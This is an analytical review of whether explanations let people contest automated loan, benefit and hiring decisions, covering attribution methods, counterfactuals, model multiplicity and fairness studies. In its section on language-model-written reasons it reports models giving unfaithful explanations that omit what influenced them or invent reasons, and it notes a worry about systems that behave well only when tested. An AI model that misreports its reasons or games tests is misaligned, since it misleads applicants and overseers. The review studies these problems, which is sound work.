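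*Local Additive Feature Attribution* partly defends attribution methods. It argues that methods that calculate different quantities should give different answers, so disagreement is a sign of instability only if the methods share the same comparison, settings and rule for missing inputs. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a short list of intuitive requirements. This means the methods can disagree without malfunctioning, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and isn't told what question the list answers.

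Tests of which explanation is most faithful to the model also give conflicting answers. Shanklin and colleagues describe one, called sufficiency, that keeps only the inputs an explanation names and measures how well they still support the model's result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and measures how much the support falls.

Suppose a model adds a penalty for anyone with either a recent default or an unpaid tax bill, and a man has both. An explanation that names only the default does well on sufficiency, because the default alone triggers the penalty, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the tax bill keeps the penalty in place when the default is removed. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete standard until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to convey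 about the model.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

This variety would do little harm if the person choosing the explanation shared the applicant's aims. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, with adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. Engineers benefit from several explanations because each may reveal something new. In a dispute, the applicant may use the bank's explanation against it, so the bank has a reason to pick the one that helps her least.

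The bank can influence the explanation through its choice of method, the method's settings, the data it uses for comparison, and the model itself. To illustrate the effect of the model, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression and a random forest trained on the same diabetes data. The two models performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person on whom they agreed. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. In a test on a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another.

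Researchers have also shown that an organisation can produce explanations that conceal its use of a forbidden criterion. Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such deceit, because a bank can get much of the same benefit by choosing among explanations that are all true of the model. If either a higher income or a different address would have got an applicant the loan, the bank can mention only the income.

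Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model generally has no "true internal reason" for its output, and that explanations produced afterwards are therefore to some degree incontestable. The second claim is too strong. If the bank tells the applicant that an income of €3,000 would have been enough, an ombudsman can have the model run with that income to check whether it returns an approval. But the applicant can't easily contest the bank's choice of that explanation, because she doesn't know what else it could have told her.

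The bank's freedom also varies from case to case. When Sudjianto and Burakov refitted their model with two other software libraries and kept the comparison group fixed, the leading reason stayed the same for 94% to 97% of refusals. In their simulation, the bank would have gained much more freedom by changing the comparison group than by changing the software.

### Inputs that interact, overlap or stand in for others

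Some explanations mislead because they treat inputs as separate causes when the model combines them. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the model's measure of risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use. A notice limited to two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries.

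But correcting either input the notice omits would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either input it names. If the bank has recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice gives her no reason to check that entry.

The bank could instead rank each input by how much the score would fall if that input alone changed. This works here but fails for the man with a default and an unpaid tax bill. Removing only one of them leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither any weight. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases, but they ask whoever designs a notice to explain why the chosen way of dividing joint effects serves the notice's purpose.

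In public benefits, any one of several facts is often enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for American public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in. Either fact disqualifies them. A language model given the rules and the application wrote an explanation that mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

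Arunkumar V encoded seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and calculated the outcome for every combination of facts. In six of the seven, when several independent reasons applied, people could almost never reverse a refusal using a single correct reason. Checking the stated reason for accuracy couldn't detect this problem, because the reason was true. Anyone could read these rules, so a more transparent system would not have helped. Listing every applicable rule would have solved the problem, at least where the person could change the facts. Asking language models to list them all improved the explanations from every open model that had room to improve.

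Inputs may also carry the same information. If two entries record the same missed payment, the payment is informative, but neither entry adds anything once the lender knows the other. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, instalment debt looked like a useful predictor by itself but added almost nothing once the rest of the record was known. Whether a lender should call the debt a reason depends on whether "reason" means something associated with risk or something that adds to what the lender already knew.

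Overlap is especially troubling when an input is a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. If postcode, type of phone and shopping habits each carry a little information about ethnicity, each may receive a small share of the score, and ethnicity will never appear in the explanation. In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that finding bias through explanations depends on who provides them, what resources their readers have, and what the methods can detect.

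An explanation that openly names a characteristic may still not show why it lowers a score. The Austrian employment agency's planned system rated a jobseeker's chances lower if she was a woman. Such a result may come from data that misrepresent women's prospects, or from accurate data about a labour market that treats women unfairly. Fahimi and colleagues distinguish the two because the agency can correct the first within the system, while the second calls for political or social action. A feature attribution could be the same in both cases, so a jobseeker who saw it would not know which remedy to demand.

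### Scores that feed other scores

A lender's model may include a credit score that another firm calculated. The lender can trace its recommendation back to that score but may be unable to go further. Suppose the firm gives an applicant 640 and the lender requires 650. The firm reports that late payments lowered her score by 60 points and the number of cards she holds lowered it by 15. Late payments had the larger effect, but removing either problem would raise her score above 650. The firm may not know the lender's threshold, and the lender may not know how the firm calculated the points.

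If both organisations explain their part, the applicant has to combine two lists that may use different comparison groups. The CFPB commentary addresses part of this problem. Under it, a lender can't meet its duty to explain a refusal just by passing on the key factors behind a credit score, because those factors are not the lender's own reasons. But if the lender truthfully gives the score as its reason, the applicant learns very little about what to check. She needs either the two organisations together or an outsider with access to both systems to work through her case.

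### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any score, which makes a poor explanation harder to recognise. Some only put another system's explanation into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that language models could reliably repeat a ranking of inputs when given one and held to strict limits on their output. Without that ranking, they might choose plausible credit factors that did not reflect the scoring model.

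Language models can make mistakes even when they are given the correct information. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), two small language models described the direction of an input's effect correctly only 71% to 76% of the time. Across all the models tested, 86% of mistakes about direction presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the adverse decision. Sometimes, when nothing in the prompt seemed to support that decision, a model made up a reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 handled most of the difficult cases correctly. A bank can catch such errors by comparing the letter with the shares it gave the language model.

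The harder case is a language model that reads the application and produces the score itself. The reasons it gives are also model output and may not match what influenced the score. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit an influential factor, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that had no influence. In its example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. If the woman's sex helps her get the higher rating but the explanation cites only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete, and the rejected man could read it and find nothing to object to.

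Models' stated reasons are known to sometimes omit what influenced their decisions. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Turpin and colleagues that models frequently rationalised stereotyped answers without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It tests whether a concept significantly affects the decisions, then sets aside the cases in which the model's reasoning mentions that concept. The tests found some unmentioned influences in hiring.

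*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, models' own explanations help predict how the models will behave. However, about 7% of explanations from frontier models, and about 15% from two small ones, were highly misleading, meaning that they led every model used as a predictor to the wrong answer. If the 7% rate carried over to refusal letters, 700 of every 10,000 applicants would receive a highly misleading explanation and have no obvious way to tell.

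Checking a letter against the file catches only some of these errors. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, tests whether a model's assessments are consistent with the candidate's résumé, but acknowledges that this can't show whether the assessments reflect the model's internal computation. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares language models' own explanations with SHAP values. This check is useful, but SHAP values depend on the comparison group, so a mismatch doesn't by itself prove that the model's explanation is wrong. Changing one fact and running the model again gives more direct evidence, though the result may vary between runs if the model answers the same input differently.

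### Simpler models, fixed comparisons and outside checks

Some critics of these methods would give up explaining complicated models and use simple ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of doing so for high-stakes decisions. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a credit formula:

Score = −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults

In this formula, a higher income or a better history lowers the risk score, and more defaults raise it. Tajouri and colleagues contrast the formula with LIME, which describes a local substitute for the model. The formula is the model, so an applicant who has it doesn't have to trust a separate explanation.

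A simple model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. The linear regression that Bordt and colleagues trained on the diabetes data performed about as well as the random forest, although one small dataset is weak evidence of how much accuracy a large lender would lose by using a simple model. Bordt and colleagues warn that requiring simple models might impede innovation. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that tests this when the model's owner has an interest in misleading people.

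A simple model doesn't produce a unique main reason either. The scorecard with a pass mark of 90 is about as simple as a model can be, and it still gave two main reasons. But the applicant doesn't need them ranked, because she can see from the scorecard that she is 15 points short and could make up the difference with repayment history, income or some of each. She can also check whether the lender gave her the right points. She couldn't do either with only a short list of reasons taken from the same scorecard.

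If a lender keeps a complicated model, a regulator could fix the comparison group or make the lender choose one before it refuses anyone. This would stop the lender from picking whichever group suits it in each case, but it would not show that the group was the right one, since Sudjianto and Burakov got different leading reasons from two groups that were both near the cutoff. When reasonable comparisons disagree, the lender could report both results. *XALIGN* recommends presenting disagreement between methods as uncertainty instead of forcing a single explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a reporting checklist. Few applicants would read it, but an ombudsman could use it to reproduce the lender's result.

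An ombudsman with access to the model and no stake in the outcome could also choose the method, or ask the applicant what she wants to know and run the comparison that answers it. An independent explainer would still have to choose, and one paid by the bank might favor it to keep its business. But the applicant could learn about alternatives the bank would rather not mention.

Bordt and colleagues argue that outside examiners should ignore the bank's explanations. An examiner can't tell whether those explanations relate to the model unless she can run it, and once she can, she might as well test it directly, for example by comparing its results for different groups on data she chooses. Even with the source code and training data, she would have no single standard for a correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues admit that researchers still have to work out which legal requirements such tests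 can assess, and that examiners may lack the resources to run them.

They are largely right to put testing first for detecting discrimination. They go too far in calling explanations useless once an examiner can run the model, because an explanation may suggest a test that nobody had thought of, as in the example of the organ algorithm and sports cars. An applicant also can't learn from equal refusal rates across two groups whether the bank used a stranger's default in her case. She can find that out from the entries the model used, regardless of which input the bank ranks first.

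## Can an explanation show that a decision is wrong?

Suppose the bank's explanation is faithful and an independent ombudsman chose the method. The applicant knows how the model treats her income and her defaults, but she may still be unable to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her. People who regard explanation as the first step expect it to reveal mistakes, as it did when doctors saw what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma, while those who want evidence and a real review doubt that explaining the model will often overturn a refusal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to settle the question with definitions and proofs, and they side with the doubters.

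### Three decisions about one person

Freiesleben and colleagues start from something the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe, such as whether a bank's loan applicant will repay or whether a school's student cheated. They then distinguish three decisions about the same person.

The normatively correct decision is the one that matches the hidden fact. If the bank's principle is to lend to people who will repay, it should approve the applicant if she will repay and refuse her otherwise. "Normatively" has a weaker meaning here than usual, because the decision is judged only by the bank's own principle, which may be a bad one.

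The epistemically correct decision is the best one the bank could make with the inputs it uses and the risk it has chosen to accept. It depends on what share of people with the applicant's inputs would actually default. If 80% would, a bank that refuses applicants whose risk of default is 60% or higher is epistemically correct to refuse her, even if she is one of the 20% who would repay.

A bank's lending decision is based on a model's estimate and the bank's file on the applicant, and either can be wrong. The model may estimate her risk of default at 80% when 50% of similar applicants default, or her file may include someone else's default.

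Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision contestable when it differs from one of the correct decisions. They add two weaker levels of contestability for errors in cases whose inputs are within a chosen distance of the applicant's.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the hidden fact | The bank refuses her, but she would have repaid |
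| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what her true inputs warrant | Half the people with her true record default, but the bank refuses her as if 80% did |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for some similar set of inputs | The model would wrongly approve someone who earns €50 more |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for some similar set of inputs | The model gives a similar person 0.8 instead of 0.7, and refusal is right either way |

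If a person's file is accurate, a wrong probability in her case is also an error among cases like hers, and a wrong decision in any of those cases means that the model got the probability wrong there. But the model can make errors in similar cases without making one in hers, and a wrong probability can still lead to the right decision.

### Contestation and recourse

An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the bank judged her correctly, so both her ability to repay and the bank's decision have to change. An applicant who contests the refusal believes she was able to repay all along, so only the decision has to change.

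*The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a bank that tells a loan applicant she would have got the loan if she had worked full-time. If she works part-time, then finds full-time work and applies again, she should get it, as long as the bank still uses the same model and nothing else has changed. But if she already worked full-time and the bank recorded her hours wrongly, the same explanation gives her grounds to contest the refusal.

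Few counterfactuals both tell an applicant how to get a better decision and help her show that the original one was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that the first purpose, recourse, needs facts she can change, such as how many internships she has done. A complaint of discrimination usually rests on facts she can't easily change, such as her race or age. People who design software to search for useful advice have good reason to leave race out, so the advice will never reveal that race made a difference.

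A counterfactual can also be poor advice. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and colleagues, who observe that a counterfactual describes a different situation but not how to reach it, and often ignores how one input affects another. For example, if the loan applicant moved to a better-paid job, she might lose the record of stable employment that takes 0.1 off her score. *Counterfactuals Without Worlds* argues that a set of inputs that flips a model's output shows how the model behaves, and that advice to a person must also cover what could really have been different for her.

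The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Mark Alfano defend recourse by arguing that people can plan their lives only if they have a dependable way to reverse bad results. That is a good reason for a bank to offer recourse to people it has judged correctly. But when the bank has misjudged someone, recourse makes her work around the bank's mistake.

### An error somewhere nearby

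Selbst and Barocas suggested that people find mistakes by comparing an explanation with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, pairing each method with a kind of intuition it might contradict. They assume in each case that the intuition is correct, which favors the idea, because intuitions can be wrong. A lender can rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even though it may seem obvious that similar people should get the same decision. A higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but a very high one may come from irregular self-employment.

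One real example comes from a public dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A decision tree allowed to grow without limit refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The two requests are almost identical, and asking for more money shouldn't help.

If the two requests deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the applicant can't tell which. Perhaps it should have approved the smaller loan, or refused the larger one too. The first of the three results is that when a person and her counterfactual are close together and ought to get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong.

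A counterexample in their appendix shows why the result goes no further. It uses a single input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5. For x below 0.5, the model wrongly doubles it:

| | x | Model's estimate | Model's decision | True probability | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.20 | Refuse |
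| Her counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | 0.26 | Refuse |

(Freiesleben and colleagues put the counterfactual at 0.25, but that value gives exactly 0.5, which isn't above the threshold.) The applicant has found a real error, but it doesn't help her, because the bank's decision about her was correct and the mistake was being too generous to her neighbour.

The second result concerns intuitions about direction, such as the belief that a higher income should never reduce someone's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this intuition is correct and LIME reports that a higher income does reduce a person's chances, at least one of the model's probabilities near that person's case must be wrong. The proof assumes that LIME took all its altered copies from the neighbourhood of the case and varied the inputs independently. It also assumes that LIME's simple formula fits the model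 closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance the income term contributes to the formula.

This conclusion is weaker than the first, because a wrong probability can still lead to a correct decision. In the same appendix, the model's estimate for x of 0.5 or more is 2 − 2x, which falls as x increases, when it should rise. Someone with x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8 instead of 0.6. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

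The third result concerns sufficient reasons. Suppose anyone with large savings and a long credit history should get a loan. An anchor shows that the model refuses 95% of nearby files that meet some other set of conditions. If more than 5% of all nearby files meet both the rule's conditions and the anchor's, they can't all be exceptions to the anchor, so the model must wrongly refuse some of them.

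Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this too shows only that there is an error somewhere. But an applicant can check whether she meets the rule herself. If she does, and the rule really is sufficient, the bank was wrong to refuse her. Their counterexample leaves this possibility open because the person in it doesn't meet the rule. This does little to help defenders of explanation, though, since the rule and the refusal are enough to prove the error without the anchor. The applicant would also struggle to find a lending rule that has no exceptions.

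An error on a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a decision, because most models make errors somewhere. A close counterfactual may not be a sign of error at all, since any threshold separates people who are almost alike, such as applicants with scores of 0.59 and 0.61. If the bank had to treat all close neighbours the same, it would have to approve everyone or no one, because a chain of small differences connects its safest applicant to its riskiest. The German case is more troubling because the model rewarded a larger request. A loan officer who saw that would have good reason to reopen the file, though he might still refuse the loan after reading it.

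These proofs cover three methods and three kinds of intuition. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the same conclusion to hold for other methods, but they haven't proved it.

### When equally good models disagree

One proposed kind of evidence about an applicant's own case is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that perform equally well overall give different results for the same person. This can happen because building a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random seed used in training.

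Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 62 would refuse the applicant while 38 would approve her. Given her inputs and the bank's threshold, either approval or refusal is epistemically correct. If approval is correct, 62 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 38 are. A bank that picks one of the 100 models at random therefore has at least a 38% chance of picking one that is wrong about her.

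The 38% is a probability over the choice of model, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. The bank has already chosen its model, which is one of the 62 that refused her. If refusal is correct, all 62 are right about her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) distinguishes multiplicity, which concerns whether an equally valid model could have made a different prediction, from whether the prediction is correct. Agreement among models doesn't prove that a decision is correct either. If all 100 models refuse someone, the bound is zero, but they may all have learned from the same faulty records.

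The bound also holds only if the file is accurate and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models drawn at random and without regard to the applicant, so that nobody can select the ones that suit them. They also show that a small sample tends to understate the disagreement. If the bank drew only three models from a large pool with the same 62–38 split, the smaller share in the sample would average about 0.24 instead of 0.38.

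Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong, by their own theorem, for a split like this one, where most models support the refusal. But the split does show that the bank can't treat its model's answer as settled, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

The number of people in this position varies. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia use to estimate whether someone will return to prison within five years of release. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random agreed about a given person 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, and most of the others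 were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also required every model to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering risk, which may have reduced disagreement. Earlier studies on other data often found more disagreement.

One proposal is to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of several models assigns. This is called a "built-in appeal" because the prisoner gets the result of a successful objection without having to make one. Compared with single models not adjusted for group differences, the policy cut the share of people wrongly rated as likely to return to prison from 43% to 28%, but raised the share wrongly rated as safe from 17% to 31%. For a bank, wrongly rating a borrower as safe means a bad loan. The policy also becomes more lenient as models are added, since one approval out of 100 would be enough. It is easier to defend for prisoners, whose liberty is at stake, than for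 ordinary borrowers.

The bank could instead try to reduce the disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that two models that differ widely about many people can't both be the best the data allow. The bank can find a large group for whom one model gives clearly higher risks than the other, then check how many of them defaulted. Say the first model averages 0.70 for the group, the second averages 0.50, and 52% defaulted. The first model overestimates the group's risk, and lowering its estimates for them by 0.18 makes it more accurate. The bank repeats the test and correction until the two models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

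The procedure guarantees agreement, but the agreed answer may still be wrong. It may also make a simple scorecard harder to read, because the corrected model need not keep its original form. A few people's cases will remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine one such person, Kasey, and suggest that because these cases are rare, an organisation could send them to a panel of experts or give the people involved the benefit of the doubt.

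Two models can nearly agree on an applicant's risk and still disagree about the loan. One may estimate the risk at 0.59 and the other at 0.61, with the decision threshold between them. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes Du and colleagues' extension of the reconciliation procedure, which makes the models agree on the best action as well as the probability.

Disagreement between models' recommendations may have much less effect on the final decision when a person uses real judgment. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data. When they sorted each model's scores into ten bands, more than 70% of applicants landed in a different band depending on the model. The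 researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. On average, a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

The university used the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Applicants have no such protection when a loan officer signs whatever the model recommends. Freiesleben and colleagues define the actual decision as the model's output compared with a threshold, so their bound describes the loan officer's decisions much better than those of the admissions officers.

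### Testing a corrected file

The second kind of evidence is a wrong input. The theorem for this case is that the original decision was epistemically wrong if the model is correct, the applicant proves her true details, and the model gives a different result for them. In the simplest case, she proves that one default on her record belongs to a stranger, the bank reruns the model, and her score falls from 0.8 to 0.55.

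The first condition, that the model is right about everyone, looks far too strong, since no bank has such a model. Freiesleben and colleagues answer that a bank could deny this condition only by questioning the model it relies on. That is a fair reply in a dispute with the bank, but it doesn't show that the new result is true. The proof also requires less than the theorem assumes. It relies only on the model being right about her corrected file, so the model can be wrong about any number of other people.

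The theorem does not help someone whose corrected score is 0.65, because the bank would still refuse her. She can object that the bank used another woman's record, but her objection is to the process, and these definitions cover only the result.

To know whether a correction matters, she needs the model's scores for a limited set of inputs that she chooses, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. Stewart's proposed right to test a model is one way to provide it. He would require organisations to run the tests on the version of the model that made the decision, since a later version might give a different score, which would prove nothing about the original. He also worries that a company could make its system behave well only during tests, as in emissions fraud, and suggests that regulators send unannounced tests.

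With what-if access, an applicant who suspects that the bank has confused her with someone else can test whether removing one default changes the decision. But she can't find out what is in her file by testing. If she doesn't know that it contains a stranger's default, she may use up her tests on changes to her income. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that the bank also tell her which personal information it used.

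### Evidence the model never used

The third kind of evidence, which Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence, concerns facts the model has no input for. Suppose both defaults are the applicant's own, the file is accurate, and 80% of people with those inputs do default, as the model predicts. If people whose defaults came from a short illness usually repay, her hospital letter could make approval the correct decision. Similarly, a professor who suspects a student of cheating would consider dated drafts and handwritten notes.

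One argument for using more information rests on the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. It is also supported by a theorem that if a bank had the best possible model for its present inputs and the best possible model for a larger set, the second model would lead to no more normatively wrong decisions, on average, than the first.

New evidence can increase the number of wrong decisions unless the threshold for refusal is 0.5. The applicant's bank refuses anyone whose risk of default is 0.6 or higher. Suppose 100 people have a risk of 0.62, so the bank refuses them all, including 38 who would have repaid. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a risk of 0.58 and the other 50 have a risk of 0.66. The bank approves the first 50, of whom 29 default, and refuses the rest, of whom 17 would have repaid. It has now made 46 wrong decisions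 instead of 38.

The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.6 makes sense if losing a good customer costs one and a half times as much as making a bad loan. If those costs are 3 and 2, the total cost falls from 38 × 3 = 114 to 29 × 2 + 17 × 3 = 109. So the theorem holds for the cost of mistakes, weighted as the threshold implies, which is enough to support using the extra evidence.

The theorem also assumes that the bank gets new evidence whether it helps or hurts the applicant, but applicants choose what to send. Someone whose defaults followed an illness will enclose the hospital letter, while someone who defaulted after a gambling spree will not mention it. The applicant herself may send the letter but leave out a new debt. If the bank lowers its risk estimates for people who write in and leaves everyone else's unchanged, it will approve too many loans. It should ask follow-up questions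 and be careful about what it infers from silence, because many people who say nothing don't know that an illness would count.

Even honest and complete evidence is hard to weigh. The bank probably has no records showing how often people repay after defaults caused by illness, so it can't calculate a new score. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the usual roles, because the applicant now has to explain why the illness changes her chances of repaying enough to change the decision. They expect the two sides to negotiate. They also accept that no one could catch some mistakes, such as refusing a person with a hopeless record who later wins the lottery and repays.

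### When the ground is forbidden

All three kinds of evidence concern mistaken predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, though they accept that people can contest decisions on those grounds too. Their conclusion about explanations therefore applies only to complaints that a prediction is wrong.

Suppose the model predicts defaults better because it uses the applicant's ethnicity. Its estimate for her may be accurate, the refusal may be epistemically correct, and she might indeed default. On the account so far, she has nothing to contest. But if the law forbids lenders to use ethnicity, a single counterfactual may be enough to defeat the refusal, by showing that the bank would have approved her if she had belonged to another group. The explanation is then direct evidence of the wrong she complains of, whether or not the prediction was right.

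Huang and Grote build their account around cases like this as well as cases of error. They define contestability as giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which for them includes having it reviewed or run again. They distinguish information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and require only the first. The proofs about nearby errors concern the second, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The odd result in the German data might well justify a review under Huang and Grote's standard.

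In an example from Huang and Grote, a model rejects a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have been hired if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he may rely on the second fact to challenge the decision, even though it isn't the smallest change and even if race wasn't the main reason for his rejection. It is enough that changing his race alone would have changed the outcome. Muralidharan and Savulescu would object that the way an algorithm reached a decision can't make a correct decision incorrect. Kenji can grant that and still complain that the employer had no right to decide that way. The employer then has to consider him again without regard to race, which doesn't guarantee him the job.

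A counterfactual about a forbidden ground, such as race, can miss discrimination. If the model has no input for race, changing an applicant's race in the file won't change the result, even though the model may still use his postcode as a stand-in. An unchanged result therefore doesn't clear the employer. A counterfactual may also need support from other facts. Kyle Behm, who was turned down for several jobs because of personality tests, could have learned that he would have got an interview with a better score. He would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered the score and that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to prove that his work was unaffected, but another applicant with the same score might not.

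In Huang and Grote's second case, a hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as being at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the rating would be different if he weren't vegan. The prediction is reasonable in general, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. Freiesleben and colleagues would class his diagnosis as overruling evidence. The counterfactual didn't prove the model wrong about him, but it showed him that the diagnosis was worth mentioning. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations are insufficient to overturn a decision, but their proofs don't rule out explanations leading people to evidence that is sufficient.

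Yaojun could make that connection only because he knew about iron, anaemia and his own condition. Huang and Grote see this reliance on background knowledge as a serious obstacle. They add that automatically choosing the most useful counterfactual for such cases would be difficult and probably very costly, because it would require knowing in advance where the model goes wrong.

The two papers agree about errors in the file. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has wrongly recorded too high a ratio of debt to income. A counterfactual that named the required ratio would reveal the mistake, since she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about her savings instead, which would not reveal the mistake. It would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

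Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to lend to everyone who will repay, so a good objection serves its interests too, whereas Huang and Grote assume that the bank may prefer to keep its mistakes hidden. Huang and Grote's assumption is safer for designing a procedure, because the bank controls nearly everything an applicant would need to challenge a decision, including any other models it has trained. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence when interests conflict. Huang and Grote simplify by assuming that no person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer does, the applicant may also have to find out how the officer interpreted the score.

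Huang and Grote's remedy is close to what-if access. They want people to put several questions of their own to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination on two yes-or-no characteristics, she has to test three changes. With six characteristics there are 63, more than the 50 tests Stewart would allow. A case worker who has seen earlier complaints about the same model would know which changes to test first.

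## Do explanations change how fair people think a decision is?

An explanation may persuade the applicant to drop the matter even if it can't show that the bank was wrong. That is good if the bank treated her properly, but bad if she had a complaint she might have won.

### Three things an experiment can measure

Experiments on explanations can measure how fair people say a decision or process is (perceived fairness), how well they can tell a fair decision from an unfair one (detection), or actual fairness. Actual fairness depends on what the organisation does, such as whether it keeps accurate files and treats similar people alike.

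Suppose researchers ask people to rate the fairness of two banks from 1 to 7. One bank keeps careful records, and the other mixes up customers who have the same name. Neither bank changes how it keeps records during the study. Without an explanation, both banks get a 3. A polite but vague letter raises both ratings to 5. A letter that lists the entries behind the refusal raises the careful bank to 5 but lowers the careless one to 2, because people spot the mistakes. On average, the vague letter adds two points and the detailed letter adds half a point. A researcher who looked only at the average would recommend the vague letter, although only the detailed one helped people tell the banks apart.

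Most of the experiments below describe one process and ask people to rate it. They can show that a letter raises ratings, but not whether the same letter would also have raised ratings of a worse process.

### Kim's loan

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision in one experiment. They measured only perceived fairness. They recruited 279 people online and analysed answers from the 267 who passed attention checks. Participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Everyone saw the ten kinds of information the bank had asked for, such as income, credit score and date of birth, but the researchers randomly varied four other features of the story.

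| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | None; or the weight of each piece of information, with changes that would have led to approval |
| Human oversight | None; or a bank employee checks the decision when the system's confidence is low |
| Contestation | None; or Kim can object and add information, which goes through the same process again; or a new human reviewer decides afresh from the original information |
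| Purpose of the loan | A home; or a holiday |

The researchers chose this explanation after a preliminary study with 58 people, in which the combination of weights and possible changes was the most popular of five options. In the main experiment, participants answered questions on a scale from −3 to 3. Four questions covered informational fairness, for example whether the bank's information was thorough and understandable. Seven covered procedural fairness, including voice, consistency, bias and whether Kim could get a mistake corrected. One covered the overall fairness of the process.

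Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness and accounted for roughly 22% of the variation in them once the effects of the other features were set aside (partial eta squared = 0.22). The chance to contest the decision raised ratings of procedural fairness (partial eta squared = 0.14), and the two ways of contesting it worked about equally well. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one.

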